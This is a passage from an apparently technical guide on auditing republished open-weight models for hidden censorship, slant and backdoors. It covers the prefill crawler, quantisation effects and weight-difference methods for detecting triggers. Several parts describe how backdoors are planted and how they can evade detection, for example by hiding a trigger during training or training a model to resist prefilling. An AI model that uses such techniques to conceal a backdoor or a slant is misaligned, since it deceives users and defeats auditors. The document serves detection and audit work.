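To check whether the Chinese models were simply weaker or more cautious, Pan and Xu looked at their 30 questions on less sensitive subjects, where the gap in refusals was much smaller. As a group, these questions serve the same purpose as the neutral half of a matched pair, but they are not matched one by one with the sensitive questions, so differences in difficulty or wording may remain. Because Pan and Xu compared unrelated models, they could show that the models behaved differently but not that anyone had altered a particular one. They also caution that their study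 does not prove that regulation caused the difference.

### Why refusal counts miss slant

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, found far more suppression in DeepSeek-R1 when they looked beyond refusals. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, an organisation that archives censored Chinese content, and asked the model in Chinese to comment on each. The model returned an error or an empty answer for only twelve topics (1.9 per cent).

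DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the researchers could compare the two texts. They scored each topic by dividing the number of topic words in the answer by the number in the reasoning. On 72 topics, about 11 per cent, the score was zero, meaning the model had reasoned about the topic but used none of the topic words in its answer. Counting refusals would have classed all 72 as normal answers.

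Qiu and colleagues also passed R1's reasoning to another model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated V3's answer as what R1 would have written without suppression. On questions about specific events, words such as "transparency" often appeared in V3's answer but not in R1's. On broader subjects, R1 used "innovation" more often than V3 on 49 topics and less often on 17. The researchers connect this with the language of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

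The evidence for slant is weaker than the evidence for omission. R1 also tended to leave out words such as "dimension" and "core", so some of the differences may reflect how the two models write. Counting words can also wrongly flag a paraphrase as an omission, and it would not detect distorted facts in an answer that repeats the topic's name.

Qiu and colleagues found no suppression in their comparison group, but it contained only 20 topics unrelated to Chinese politics. A model that dropped the topic from 11 per cent of its answers on every subject would still produce no cases in 20 about one time in ten. Matched pairs would have provided a larger control group with more similar questions. They also used DeepSeek's own service, so some of the twelve refusals may have come from a filter outside the model.

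More recent studies, too, found slanted answers as well as refusals. Ozerov reports that DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, but that other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed official positions instead. The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 topics and found that only 17 to 41 per cent of their answers were balanced, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). The rest repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. China Media Project (2026) concludes that Alibaba's Qwen3 models refuse some questions and give positive information on anything related to China.

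US officials have therefore given Chinese models separate scores for whether they engaged with a question and how closely their answers followed Beijing's talking points, according to The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*.

Auditors then have to decide how to count refusals in the second score. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and averages 0.1 on the other 60, on a scale like Ozerov's. Leaving out the refusals gives a lean of 0.1. Scoring each refusal as zero gives 0.06, and scoring it as +1 gives 0.46. Ozerov lets readers switch between these options. *Model Audit*, a follow-up to a study of how state media influence language models, excludes any prompt the model refused in either of two languages. It notes that a refusal would otherwise usually lose to a substantive answer.

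Excluding refusals from the framing score is reasonable when they are rare, but it would make a copy look neutral if it refuses the most damaging questions and answers the rest normally. The analyst should report the refusal rate beside the framing score and check whether the conclusion changes if refusals count as zero or as the most extreme score.

### Scoring without knowing which model answered

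A thorough comparison can produce thousands of answers, so auditors often use a judge model, a language model that scores other models' answers. The judge's input should not identify which model wrote each answer.

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested how attributing a text to a source changes the way models judge it. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and one from Mistral) assessed 4,800 statements on 24 topics. They agreed more than 90 per cent of the time when given only the text. According to the University of Zurich, agreement fell sharply when the researchers attributed the same text to a fictional source, and all four models, including DeepSeek's, showed a strong anti-Chinese bias. A judge model told that an answer came from a Chinese model may therefore score it partly on its origin.

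The analyst blinds the scoring by removing the models' names and any sentence in which a model identifies itself, then shuffling both models' answers together. To compare framing, the judge can read two answers to the same question and choose the one more favourable to the bank. The analyst should show the judge each pair in both orders, because judges may prefer whichever answer comes first.

Blind scoring does not remove a judge model's own bias. *Cross-Model Audit*, a companion to *Model Audit*, uses two judges of different origin, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V3.2, and reports results for each and for both together. Its 828 prompts cover six countries, their leaders and their institutions, so the design can reveal a slant towards any of the six governments.

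Judges can also miss evasive answers that sound helpful, which a model trained to suppress a topic might give. Anthropic measured the political even-handedness of several models with a Claude model as the judge, then had OpenAI's GPT-5 re-score a sample of 250 prompts. The two judges disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, a manual check found that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed even when one of them sounded helpful but did not engage with the request.

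The analyst therefore needs people to score a random sample, also without knowing which model wrote what. Percentage agreement can be misleading. If 20 of 200 answers suppress something and the judge flags none of them, it still agrees with the human scorers 90 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, (p − e)/(1 − e), corrects for chance agreement, where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. In this example both are 0.9, so kappa is zero and the judge does no better than chance. Pan and Xu's accuracy scores matched human judgements 83 per cent of the time, so many individual answers may still be scored wrongly.

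A comparison can still be valid despite these errors. Suppose a judge correctly flags 80 per cent of suppressed answers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of frank ones. If the copy suppresses 60 per cent of its answers and the parent 4 per cent, the judge will report 50 and 8 per cent, a difference of 42 points instead of 56. A judge with the same error rates on both models shrinks a real difference but does not create one. A judge whose error rates differ between the models can create a false difference, for example if it is more likely to flag the formal style that one model learned from company filings. The human sample should therefore include answers from both models in every language tested.

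### Testing the paired difference

Suppose the analyst writes 40 matched pairs of prompts about bad loans and runs every prompt ten times on each model, which gives 1,600 answers. The judge marks an answer as evasive if it leaves out more than half of the key points.

| | State-owned bank | Comparable private banks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour-8B-Finance | 62% | 12% | 50 points |
| Harbour-8B | 15% | 10% | 5 points |

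The finance model is 50 points more evasive about the state-owned bank than about private banks. Harbour-8B already had a gap of 5 points, perhaps because it has less information about the state-owned bank or because the pairs are not perfectly matched. Subtracting Harbour-8B's gap from the finance model's gives an estimated change of 45 points. The subtraction also cancels out any fault in the pairs that affects both models equally.

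To judge whether the 45 points could be due to chance, the analyst repeats the subtraction for each of the 40 pairs and looks at how much the results vary. With a standard deviation of 50 points, the standard error is 50/√40, or about 8, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 29 to 61 points. The sample size is the 40 pairs, not the 1,600 answers, because the ten answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. Treating them as independent would make the result look much more certain than it is.

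A sign-flip test needs fewer assumptions. If the finance model had not changed in the suspected way, each pair's result would be as likely to be negative as positive. The analyst randomly flips the signs of the 40 results, recalculates the average and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as large as the original average.

The number of pairs needed depends on how small a change the analyst wants to find. With the same variation, about a dozen pairs would usually reveal a change of 45 points, but detecting a change of 10 points would take about 200. Repeating the same questions more times cannot fully make up for having too few. An analyst who tests several topics should also apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction.

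### At least 94 changed verdicts in a Qwen model

On 31 October 2026, Interpretic AI, a company that publishes modified models, released a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and said it had removed the model's censorship. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, Interpretic asked both the original and modified models Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese, then used another language model to classify each answer as censored or not. On the 113 questions that Interpretic counted as politically sensitive, 98 of the original model's answers were classified as censored (86.7 per cent), compared with four of the modified model's (3.5 per cent).

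The company published only the totals, but they limit how many verdicts can have changed. If the four questions that the modified model censored were all among the 98 that the original censored, then 94 verdicts changed, all from censored to uncensored. If the original censored none of those four, then 98 verdicts changed from censored to uncensored and four changed the other way, for a total of 102. McNemar's test, which uses only the changed verdicts, gives z = 94/√94, or about 9.7, in the first case and 94/√102, or about 9.3, in the second, and chance cannot plausibly explain either result.

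The main doubt is about the measurement, because Interpretic tested its own product, did not name the judge, and did not say whether anyone had checked the judge's verdicts by hand. Interpretic described its method only as a "targeted weight edit" and released no paper or code. anoni.net had found no independent replication as of 1 November.

A judge that recognised only refusals would pass a modified model that answered every question with official doctrine. Interpretic warns that a substantive answer is not necessarily correct. Someone could quickly check for evasive or slanted answers by reading a random 50 of the 109 that passed. If they found none, the true share among answers of this kind would probably be below 6 per cent.

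Results depend heavily on the test. In November 2026 the US company Nous Research published Arete-27B, another modification of the same Qwen model, along with its 803 test prompts and training data. According to *Arete-27B* (2026), a Korean-language summary, the share of answers that adopted the Chinese government's position fell from 22 per cent in the original model to 0.9 per cent in Arete-27B. Interpretic's figure for the original was 86.7 per cent, but Interpretic asked in Chinese and counted censored answers, while Nous asked in English and counted answers that took the government's side. An auditor should not compare a copy's score on one test with its parent's score on another.

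Nous ran Arete and the original Qwen at temperature zero but the other models at 0.6. This does not affect the comparison between Arete and Qwen, but it makes their scores harder to compare with the other models'.

### If no reference is neutral

One objection to all these comparisons is that the reference model has its own biases. American models also show Chinese government influence. Fortune (2026) reports that when researchers asked Claude Sonnet the same political questions in Chinese and another language, the Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 68.8 per cent of the time. Without a language effect, the figure would be about 50. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of censorship in every model it tested.

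The standards used to measure slant are not neutral either. Ozerov's definition of a positive description openly relies on a Western liberal-democratic view. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) states that the company trained the model to "reinforce Western values", and argues that the leading AI companies share a very similar worldview and have all shown political bias. Someone who rejects those values could reasonably treat Arete's parent model, Qwen, as neutral and Arete as slanted.

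But an audit of a republished model tests whether the copy behaves differently from its parent, so the parent can serve as the reference even if it isn't neutral. Arete differs sharply from Qwen on political questions, whether or not one welcomes the change. Adding censorship to an open model would produce a difference in the opposite direction. If Harbour-8B and the finance model both praised the state-owned bank, the difference would be zero, and the analyst could report that the republisher had not changed this behaviour, but not that the finance model was unbiased.

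This reply works best for refusals and facts that anyone can check in the bank's accounts. Framing is harder to score, because even a difference in framing depends on the judge's idea of what favours the bank. The analyst can publish the answers and scoring instructions, and repeat the scoring with judges from different countries. If judges with opposing biases all find the finance model more favourable to the bank than Harbour-8B is, one judge's bias is unlikely to explain the result.

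The pension fund may care less about who changed the finance model than about whether it can trust the model's answers about the bank. To find out, the analyst has to compare those answers with the bank's filings and the regulator's records, because Harbour-8B's answers may leave out the same facts.

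## Searching for suppressed topics that no test list contains

The pension fund's analyst knew to ask about the state-owned bank because Harbour-8B-Finance had already given vague answers about it. If the republisher had also trained the model to avoid a mining company, matched pairs about the bank would not reveal that, no matter how many the analyst wrote.

### What a fixed list misses

A fixed list of questions can find suppression only on subjects its author thought to include. Pan and Xu could start from documented censorship because the Chinese government has left a long record of it. A company or private republisher may have left no such record. Even where censorship is well documented, models can refuse requests that nobody would think to list. For example, Pan and Xu could not get travel advice about the Great Wall from DeepSeek.

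Lists also go out of date. *An Empirical Analysis of Web Censorship Lists* (2017) notes that China's Great Firewall blocks sites within hours of their becoming newsworthy and unblocks them just as quickly when public attention moves on. A downloaded model's weights, by contrast, keep whatever suppression they had when training ended, so an auditor should include subjects that were sensitive then, even if people have since forgotten them.

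Publishers who remove censorship from a model often measure their success with their own list of questions. Hirundo, which had found the gaps in Qwen3-Coder's code security, published a modified version of the model. The share of censored, slanted or propagandistic answers fell from 46.6 to 4.0 per cent on Hirundo's own 500-question benchmark, according to *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), the Chinese edition of anoni.net's article. In additional comparisons, the modified model's code for US defence contractors still differed significantly from its code for neutral clients on one measure.

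### Ox Alpha's seven topics

A short list of test topics can miss narrow suppression. CTGT tested Ox Alpha, the anonymous model that Z.ai later released as GLM-5.3-Flash, with matched pairs of sensitive and neutral questions. The test appears to be the one described in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026). That test has 76 political pairs and uses four judge models from different American companies to score each answer for censorship from 0 to 100.

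The Next Web reports that seven topics accounted for almost all of Ox Alpha's suppression score, and the other 68 pairs contributed effectively nothing. (That makes 75 pairs, perhaps because one was invalid, as happened with some models in the earlier study.) Ox Alpha answered questions about Xinjiang and Taiwan much as an American model would. But on questions about Xi Jinping personally and the Chinese government's legitimacy at home, CTGT could not statistically distinguish Ox Alpha from DeepSeek V4 Flash, the most censored model CTGT had tested.

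An average hides a gap that is concentrated in a few pairs. Yu and colleagues found that V4 Flash scored 45 points higher on sensitive questions than on neutral ones, and that the sensitive question scored higher in 87 per cent of the pairs. Ox Alpha's overall score was about a sixth of V4 Flash's, which would be a gap of 7 or 8 points. If seven pairs produced nearly all of that gap, the average gap on those seven was about 80 points.

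One frank answer is therefore weak evidence that a model is uncensored. Ozerov asked GLM-5.3-Flash whether China violates human rights, and it replied "Yes" and described extensive documentation of the violations. A single refusal can also mislead. According to The Next Web, CTGT asked Ox Alpha the same question about Liu Xiaobo twice with the same settings, and the model refused the first time and answered fully the second.

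CTGT published these results before Z.ai released the weights, so it had to test the model through a service. A filter or hidden instruction in that service could have caused some of the suppression. Repeating the test on the downloaded weights would show how much of the suppression comes from the model itself.

### How many prompts a random search needs

Suppose an auditor draws ten of the 76 topics at random. The chance that the first is not one of the seven suppressed topics is 69/76. If it isn't, the chance for the second is 68/75, and so on. Multiplying the ten fractions gives a chance of about 36 per cent that the auditor misses all seven.

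Drawing 26 topics would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the seven suppressed topics. Finding all seven is much harder. An auditor who tested 75 of the 76 topics would still have a 9 per cent chance (7/76) of missing one.

An auditor who tries n random prompts has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of missing the suppression altogether, where p is the share of prompts affected. If 1 per cent of prompts are affected, the auditor needs 299 prompts for a 95 per cent chance of trying at least one affected prompt, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The number rises if the model suppresses those answers only some of the time.

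| Share of prompts affected | Prompts needed if the model always suppresses the answer | Prompts needed if it does so 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 99 |
| 1% | 299 | 998 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,985 |

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every suppressed answer and draws the prompts at random from a defined collection. The analyst could draw them from questions the pension fund's staff have asked, and the result would then apply to that kind of use. But if the fund follows thousands of companies, questions about one mining company might make up less than 0.1 per cent of the collection.

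If the possible subjects can be listed, testing all of them is better. The analyst could ask both Harbour-8B and the finance model the same question about every company in the fund's portfolio, then look for the companies on which their answers differ most. This could reveal the mining company even if nobody had suspected it. It would not help with events or ideas, which nobody can list completely.

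### The Iterated Prefill Crawler

Another approach is to have the model list the topics itself. In *Auditing AI Bias*, Rager and Bau (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 about the Tiananmen Square protests and prefilled the start of its reasoning with a statement that it must not mention the following points. The model continued with a numbered list that included Falun Gong, Tibetan independence and Uighur separatists, none of which the researchers had suggested. They warned that they did not yet understand how such lists related to the model's behaviour.

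Rager and colleagues then built the Iterated Prefill Crawler, which checks whether the model refuses to discuss the topics it lists. The crawler starts with one general term, "a sensitive topic", and repeats three steps.

1. **Generate terms.** The crawler picks a random term from those collected so far and asks the model about it. It starts the model's answer, or its reasoning if it has any, with a phrase such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes". The model continues the list, and the crawler keeps the first ten entries, because longer lists tend to repeat themselves.
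2. **Remove duplicates.** The crawler translates Chinese terms into English and converts each term into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It drops terms whose embeddings are too similar to one it already has. The researchers chose the cut-off using 154 pairs of terms that they had labelled by hand.
3. **Test for refusal.** The crawler has the model write six requests for help related to each new term, then submits those requests without the prefilled phrase. If the model refuses to write or answer at least half of them, the term counts as refused and can start another round.

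The third step is necessary because the prefilled phrase could lead the model to invent a prohibition. After the crawl, a language model groups the refused terms into topics because the embeddings leave many duplicates.

The test cannot reliably detect intermittent suppression. If a model refuses requests on a topic 30 per cent of the time, and the six requests are independent, there is only about a 26 per cent chance that it will refuse at least three. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these topics but also produce more false alarms.

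### Results on Tulu and DeepSeek-R1

To find out how many refused topics the crawler would miss, the researchers tested it on Tulu-3-8B, a fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B, because its public safety data cover a known set of 36 topics that it should refuse or handle differently. For comparison, they asked the model directly, in various ways, what it would refuse to discuss.

According to the abstract, the crawler found 31 of the 36 topics, but the results table adds up to 30, or 83 per cent. The text supports the lower figure, because it names six topics that neither method found. Simply asking found 28 topics (stated as 77 per cent) and needed fewer prompts. The two topics that only the crawler found were subjective questions and requests for types of output that the model cannot produce, such as images. A difference of two topics could easily be due to chance, so the Tulu test gives little reason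 to prefer the crawler.

Direct questioning revealed most of Tulu's restrictions, but it did not reveal DeepSeek-R1-70B's suppression of topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The crawler did find that DeepSeek-R1-70B refused questions on Taiwan, human rights, censorship and China's political system. Training a model to avoid a subject may also teach it not to mention the avoidance.

The crawler found these political topics without being given a list, but a well-informed auditor would have listed them anyway. The experiment shows that the method can find familiar forms of censorship. It is less clear how well it would find an unusual topic that a private republisher chose to suppress.

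### R1-1776 and its 8-bit version

To turn DeepSeek-R1 into R1-1776, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and built a multilingual training set of 40,000 prompts about them, according to *R1dacted* (2025). Perplexity also released a smaller version, R1-1776-70B, made from DeepSeek's R1-70B.

Perplexity AI's model card *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B* describes a fixed test of more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and judge models assessed how likely each model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. The "China Censorship" score fell from 80.53 for the parent model to 0.2 for R1-1776-70B, while scores for mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed.

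Rager and colleagues used their crawler to find ten clusters of political topics that the 8-bit version of Perplexity's model refused to discuss and the 16-bit version did not. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit version skipped its reasoning and apologised that it could not answer, while the 16-bit version described the protests. Perplexity had evaluated the model at full precision but was serving the 8-bit version to users.

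The researchers present this as evidence that open-ended search can find what a fixed benchmark misses. But any list of topics censored in China would include Tiananmen Square, so Perplexity's benchmark would probably have exposed the problem if the company had run it on the version it was serving instead of a different one. Hugging Face lists 18 quantised versions of the 70-billion-weight model, and the score on the model card doesn't show whether any of them is censored.

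Later research makes rounding alone a less convincing explanation for the refusals. Studies of unlearning (fine-tuning meant to make a model forget something) have found that quantisation can bring back what the model had forgotten, because rounding erases small changes to the weights. But 4-bit quantisation is much more likely to do this than 8-bit. In an example from *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), the rounding step is 12.5 at 4 bits and 0.78125 at 8 bits. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) also concludes that 8-bit steps are often fine enough to preserve the changes.

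Changes much smaller than a rounding step can survive requantising if they are spread over many weights. In the earlier example, training moved every weight by 0.0005 and the step was 0.0063, so about 8 per cent of the weights crossed a rounding boundary. Each of those moved by a full step, which kept the average change at 0.0005. *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (2026) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the ratio of the surviving change to the rounding noise grows as √(d × change/step), where d is the number of weights changed. For a million weights in this example, the ratio is √(1,000,000 × 0.08), or about 280. The change can still disappear if the old and new weights are so close to zero that they all round to zero.

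None of this rules out rounding in R1-1776's case. A few very large weights could have made the rounding steps unusually coarse, or the 8-bit version may have run with different software or a different template. An auditor could test this by rounding the published 16-bit weights to 8 bits with several methods and repeating the questions with everything else unchanged.

### Crawling a copy and its parent

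To check a republished model, the auditor should run the crawler on both the copy and its parent and combine the two lists of topics. Each crawl follows a random path, so a topic may be missing from the parent's list only because it never came up. The auditor can then ask both models new questions about every topic on the combined list, using the paired comparison described earlier. Refusals that both models share probably came from the parent.

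Rager and colleagues note that choosing the starting terms can focus the search on a particular field. The pension fund's analyst might start with "a sensitive topic in banking" or "a company I should not criticise". The position of the prefilled phrase also affects which topics the search finds. On R1-1776-70B, placing the phrase at the start of the reasoning recovered 16 of 17 topic groups but missed historical events in China, which some other positions found.

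The auditor should also crawl in more than one language. When Rager and Bau repeated their experiment in Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 listed broad categories, such as misconduct by the government or the Communist Party, instead of particular events. *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* reports that SpeechMap, a public research project, found that Qwen3 censored criticism of China most thoroughly in Chinese, but also in English and, less consistently, in Finnish.

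A publisher could try to defeat the crawler by training a model to resist prefilling. Researchers have already trained models to abandon an unsafe answer after starting it. An auditor who has the files can also try other ways to draw out suppressed information. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* found that prefilling, running a model without its chat template, and giving it a few example answers first were among the most effective methods.

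### Slant and topics the model never names

The crawler's test counts refusals, so it misses slanted answers. For example, it would miss the five of Ox Alpha's 76 answers to sensitive questions that opened with the official phrasing of the Chinese state. *Refusal Steering* (2025) uses a judge model with twelve categories of refusal to identify answers that evade a question without openly refusing it. An auditor could add a similar judge to the crawler's third step, but the first step would still ask only for topics the model avoids, and so may miss subjects the model discusses freely but with a slant.

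DeepSeek-R1-70B often skipped its reasoning when it suppressed something, which gives auditors another clue. In a balanced sample of 300 answers, Rager and colleagues found that 96 per cent of refusals had no reasoning. Many other answers also had none, including short replies to harmless questions and longer ones that followed the Communist Party's position. Missing reasoning could therefore help an auditor choose which answers to read for slant, though it doesn't prove that an answer is slanted. When the researchers made the model skip its reasoning on 100 harmless requests, it refused only three.

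The crawler also depends on the model's ability to name what it avoids. Rager and colleagues point out that a model may consistently refuse a topic without having learned to describe it as forbidden. Harbour-8B-Finance might have learned to be vague whenever the mining company's name appears, but never list the company as a sensitive topic. The analyst would then have to ask about the company by name, or find the change in the weights or internal activations.

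## Reading the change from the difference in weights

If Harbour-8B-Finance was trained to be vague about the mining company, that training changed its weights, and the analyst can compare them with Harbour-8B's.

The weight difference for a matrix is ΔW = W′ − W, where W′ is the copy's matrix and W the reference model's. Calculating it doesn't require running either model, but both must have the same architecture and their weights must be in a common format. Comparing two models with 8 billion weights each produces 8 billion differences, so the analyst has to look for patterns instead of reading the numbers one by one.

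### Splitting a matrix into patterns

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by size. Here is a tiny weight difference, in thousandths, and its two patterns.

| | Weight difference | Larger pattern | Smaller pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, −1.5 |
| Row 2 | 4, 5 | 4.5, 4.5 | −0.5, 0.5 |

Each pattern responds to one kind of input and pushes the output in one direction. Multiplying the larger pattern by the input (1, 1) gives (3, 9), while the smaller pattern gives zero. With the input (1, −1), the larger pattern gives zero and the smaller one gives (3, −1). The singular vectors are the input and output directions of each pattern, scaled to length 1.

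A pattern's singular value is the factor by which it stretches an input that fits it exactly. The input (1, 1) has length 1.41 and the output (3, 9) has length 9.49, so the larger pattern's singular value is about 6.7. The smaller pattern's is about 2.2. The squared singular values are 45 and 5, so the larger pattern accounts for 90 per cent of the total squared difference.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can contain 4,096 such patterns, but a rank-16 adapter can add only 16, because the first of its two thin matrices reduces the input to 16 numbers. If the model card lists a rank-16 adapter but the analyst finds 32 large singular values, the publisher may have merged a second adapter or used a larger one. Full fine-tuning has no such limit, though its changes may still be concentrated in a few patterns.

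### Where the weights changed, and by how much

The simplest summary is a map with one cell for each matrix, shaded by the size of its difference. Size is usually measured by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is about 7.1 for the small matrix above. If a cell is exactly zero, the publisher left that matrix unchanged. A single shaded cell suggests a direct edit, like the one that produced PoisonGPT. The analyst can check whether the map fits the training described on the model card.

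The map of weight changes doesn't show what the model learned, because training on accounting and training on evasion could change the same layers by the same amount. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in AI agents, compared poisoned models with harmless ones that had the same training except for the poisoned half of the data. The poisoned models' weights had moved further from those of the parent model, even after the same number of training steps. But an outside auditor rarely has a matching harmless model for comparison.

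Unrelated fine-tunes of the same parent model can have similar weight differences. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured how strongly a model's weight differences responded to each token in its vocabulary. The token rankings from two harmless, unrelated fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, so most of what the measurement picked up came from the parent model and not from anything a particular fine-tune had learned.

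Khilar corrected for this by comparing each token's score with its scores in clean fine-tunes, and five of these were enough. The test models had a backdoor, meaning that a trigger phrase in the prompt switched on behaviour they otherwise didn't show. In all 14 ordinary backdoored models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Without the correction, the method found nothing.

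These models had fewer than half a billion weights each. Khilar cites TrojAI, a US research programme on tampered models, which concluded that weight analysis works much less well on large, complex models. An attacker who knew the method could also hide the trigger during training without weakening the backdoor. Still, the correction is useful to the pension fund's analyst, who could collect a few ordinary fine-tunes of Harbour-8B and look for company names that produce an unusually strong response only in the finance model.

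Another clue is how concentrated the change is. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) examined 57 public models with their tendency to refuse removed, along with 37 harmless fine-tunes and merges. For each model, Hurtado calculated the share of the squared difference in the largest pattern (90 per cent in the small example) and averaged it over the middle layers. If an auditor picked one model from each group at random, the one with refusal removed would have the higher share 90 per cent of the time. Adding a measure based on activations, the numbers a model calculates internally while processing text, raised this to 95 per cent.

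A high share suggests a narrow edit but doesn't show what the edit was for. Hurtado points out that this measure cannot distinguish removing refusals from adding them, and that some harmless edits also score highly. A hub could use it to decide which uploads to examine, but not which to reject.

### Watch the Weights

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the largest patterns to find the prompts that trigger whatever behavior fine-tuning added. The method has four steps.

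1. The auditor calculates the weight difference for two matrices in each layer: the last one in the attention part and the last one in the feed-forward part. These matrices write each layer's results into the activations that later layers read.
2. SVD gives the output directions of the 20 largest patterns in each matrix. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 of them.
3. The auditor runs ordinary conversations through the copy and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction.
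4. The software flags any later prompt that falls outside one of these ranges, then widens the range to include it.

False alarms become rarer as more prompts widen the recorded ranges. If the prompts are all of the same kind, the nth has a 1/n chance of setting a new high on a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls below 1 per cent only after 256,000 prompts, but the actual rate should drop below 1 per cent sooner because a prompt that sets a new high or low on one direction often does so on several.

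The researchers tested the method on backdoored models that obeyed harmful requests when a trigger was present, and on models that others had trained to "unlearn" a subject. They counted how often the method flagged the trigger or the unlearned subject by the end of the model's answer.

| Models tested | Flagged | False positives on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors added with low-rank adapters, 5 models | 66.7–100% | 0.2–0.4% |
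| Backdoors added by full fine-tuning, averages for 3 trigger types | 93.3–100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoors added by poisoned reinforcement learning, average of 5 models | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Harry Potter unlearned | 91.0% | 1.8% |
| Hazardous biology and hacking unlearned | 36.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmful content unlearned | 95.4% | 0.9% |

The text of *Watch the Weights* gives detection rates of 93 to 100 per cent for the backdoored models, but this leaves out one model at 66.7 per cent. That model's trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan believe that these words were common in the ordinary conversations and so had already widened the normal ranges. Detection was much better when they repeated the experiment with other trigger words. Detection could be similarly weakened at the pension fund if the conversations used to set the ranges included many questions about the mining company.

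The unlearned models most resemble censored ones, because their training also made them stop discussing a subject. The method's results on them vary too widely to predict how well it would detect political suppression.

Zhong and Raghunathan also used the method to explore three widely used chat models without knowing what to look for. They ran a million conversations through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and collected the ten conversations with the highest and lowest similarity to each direction. GPT-5.1 then summarised, in at most ten words, what each set had in common.

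The summaries mentioned refusals for 5.5 per cent of Llama's directions, 5.4 per cent of Qwen's and 1.6 per cent of OLMo's. Llama had the most directions about mathematics, and Qwen had the most about emoji. When the researchers gave the models 50 prompts that suited an emoji, Qwen used emoji in 50 per cent of its answers, OLMo in 26 per cent and Llama in 6 per cent. All three models had directions related to writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

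Six of Qwen's directions had summaries that mentioned politics, including one about Chinese political essays. The other two models had none. Qwen 2.5 follows the Chinese government's position on Taiwan, but the summaries describe only the subject of the conversations, so they don't show whether training taught Qwen to slant its answers on politics, refuse to answer, or simply write better essays.

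Finding no political directions is weak evidence that the training contained no political material. OLMo's training data are public, and between 1.7 and 3.7 per cent of the sampled examples were political, yet the method found no political direction. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the examples may not have changed the model's behaviour, but the method may instead have missed a change. In a shorter account, *Weight-diff SVD for LLM Monitoring*, they acknowledge that the approach cannot prove or disprove that a model has a backdoor, because the conversations may not contain the trigger.

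An outside test in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) was less encouraging. It adapted the method to judge whether whole models had undergone harmful fine-tuning. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the adapted method scored between 0.57 and 0.66, and 0.46 on backdoored models. The test used different matrices from *Watch the Weights* and classified whole models instead of individual prompts, so it doesn't contradict the results in the table. But it suggests that the largest patterns are a poor basis for sorting harmful models from harmless ones.

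### Turning directions into words

*Watch the Weights* relies on conversations about the right subject. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) avoid this by translating the directions into words. In its final step, a model multiplies its activations by a matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score. Multiplying a direction by the same matrix shows which tokens the direction makes more probable. For a direction from a middle layer, they first apply the J++-lens, a matrix that estimates the average effect of the later layers.

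One of five backdoored models built from Qwen3.5-4B resembles a propaganda model. It was trained to criticise Elon Musk whenever he came up and to stay neutral about 20 other public figures. A judge model rated all of the backdoored model's answers about Musk as negative, compared with 1 per cent of its answers to other prompts.

The researchers then looked for twelve negative words that the model used about Musk, such as "reckless", "erratic" and "failures". The highest ranked 20th out of 72,558 tokens in a list that combined the layers. They also trained a version that avoided the words on unrelated prompts, which was meant to hide the slant from other detection methods. A negative word ranked first in that version's list. None ranked highly in a control model trained on the same prompts with neutral answers, so the method had picked up the slant and not just the subject.

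The researchers also ranked tokens by how strongly they activated the changes in the matrices that read a layer's input. "Musk" came first, but it ranked highly in the neutral control model too, so the ranking revealed the topic of the training but not its slant.

Vagueness would be harder to recognise because it has no distinctive words. The researchers had a similar problem with a backdoor that switched off refusals. They looked for refusal words instead, but found them near the top for the control model too, because it had also been learning to refuse. The analyst might find the mining company's name this way, but would still have to ask the finance model about it.

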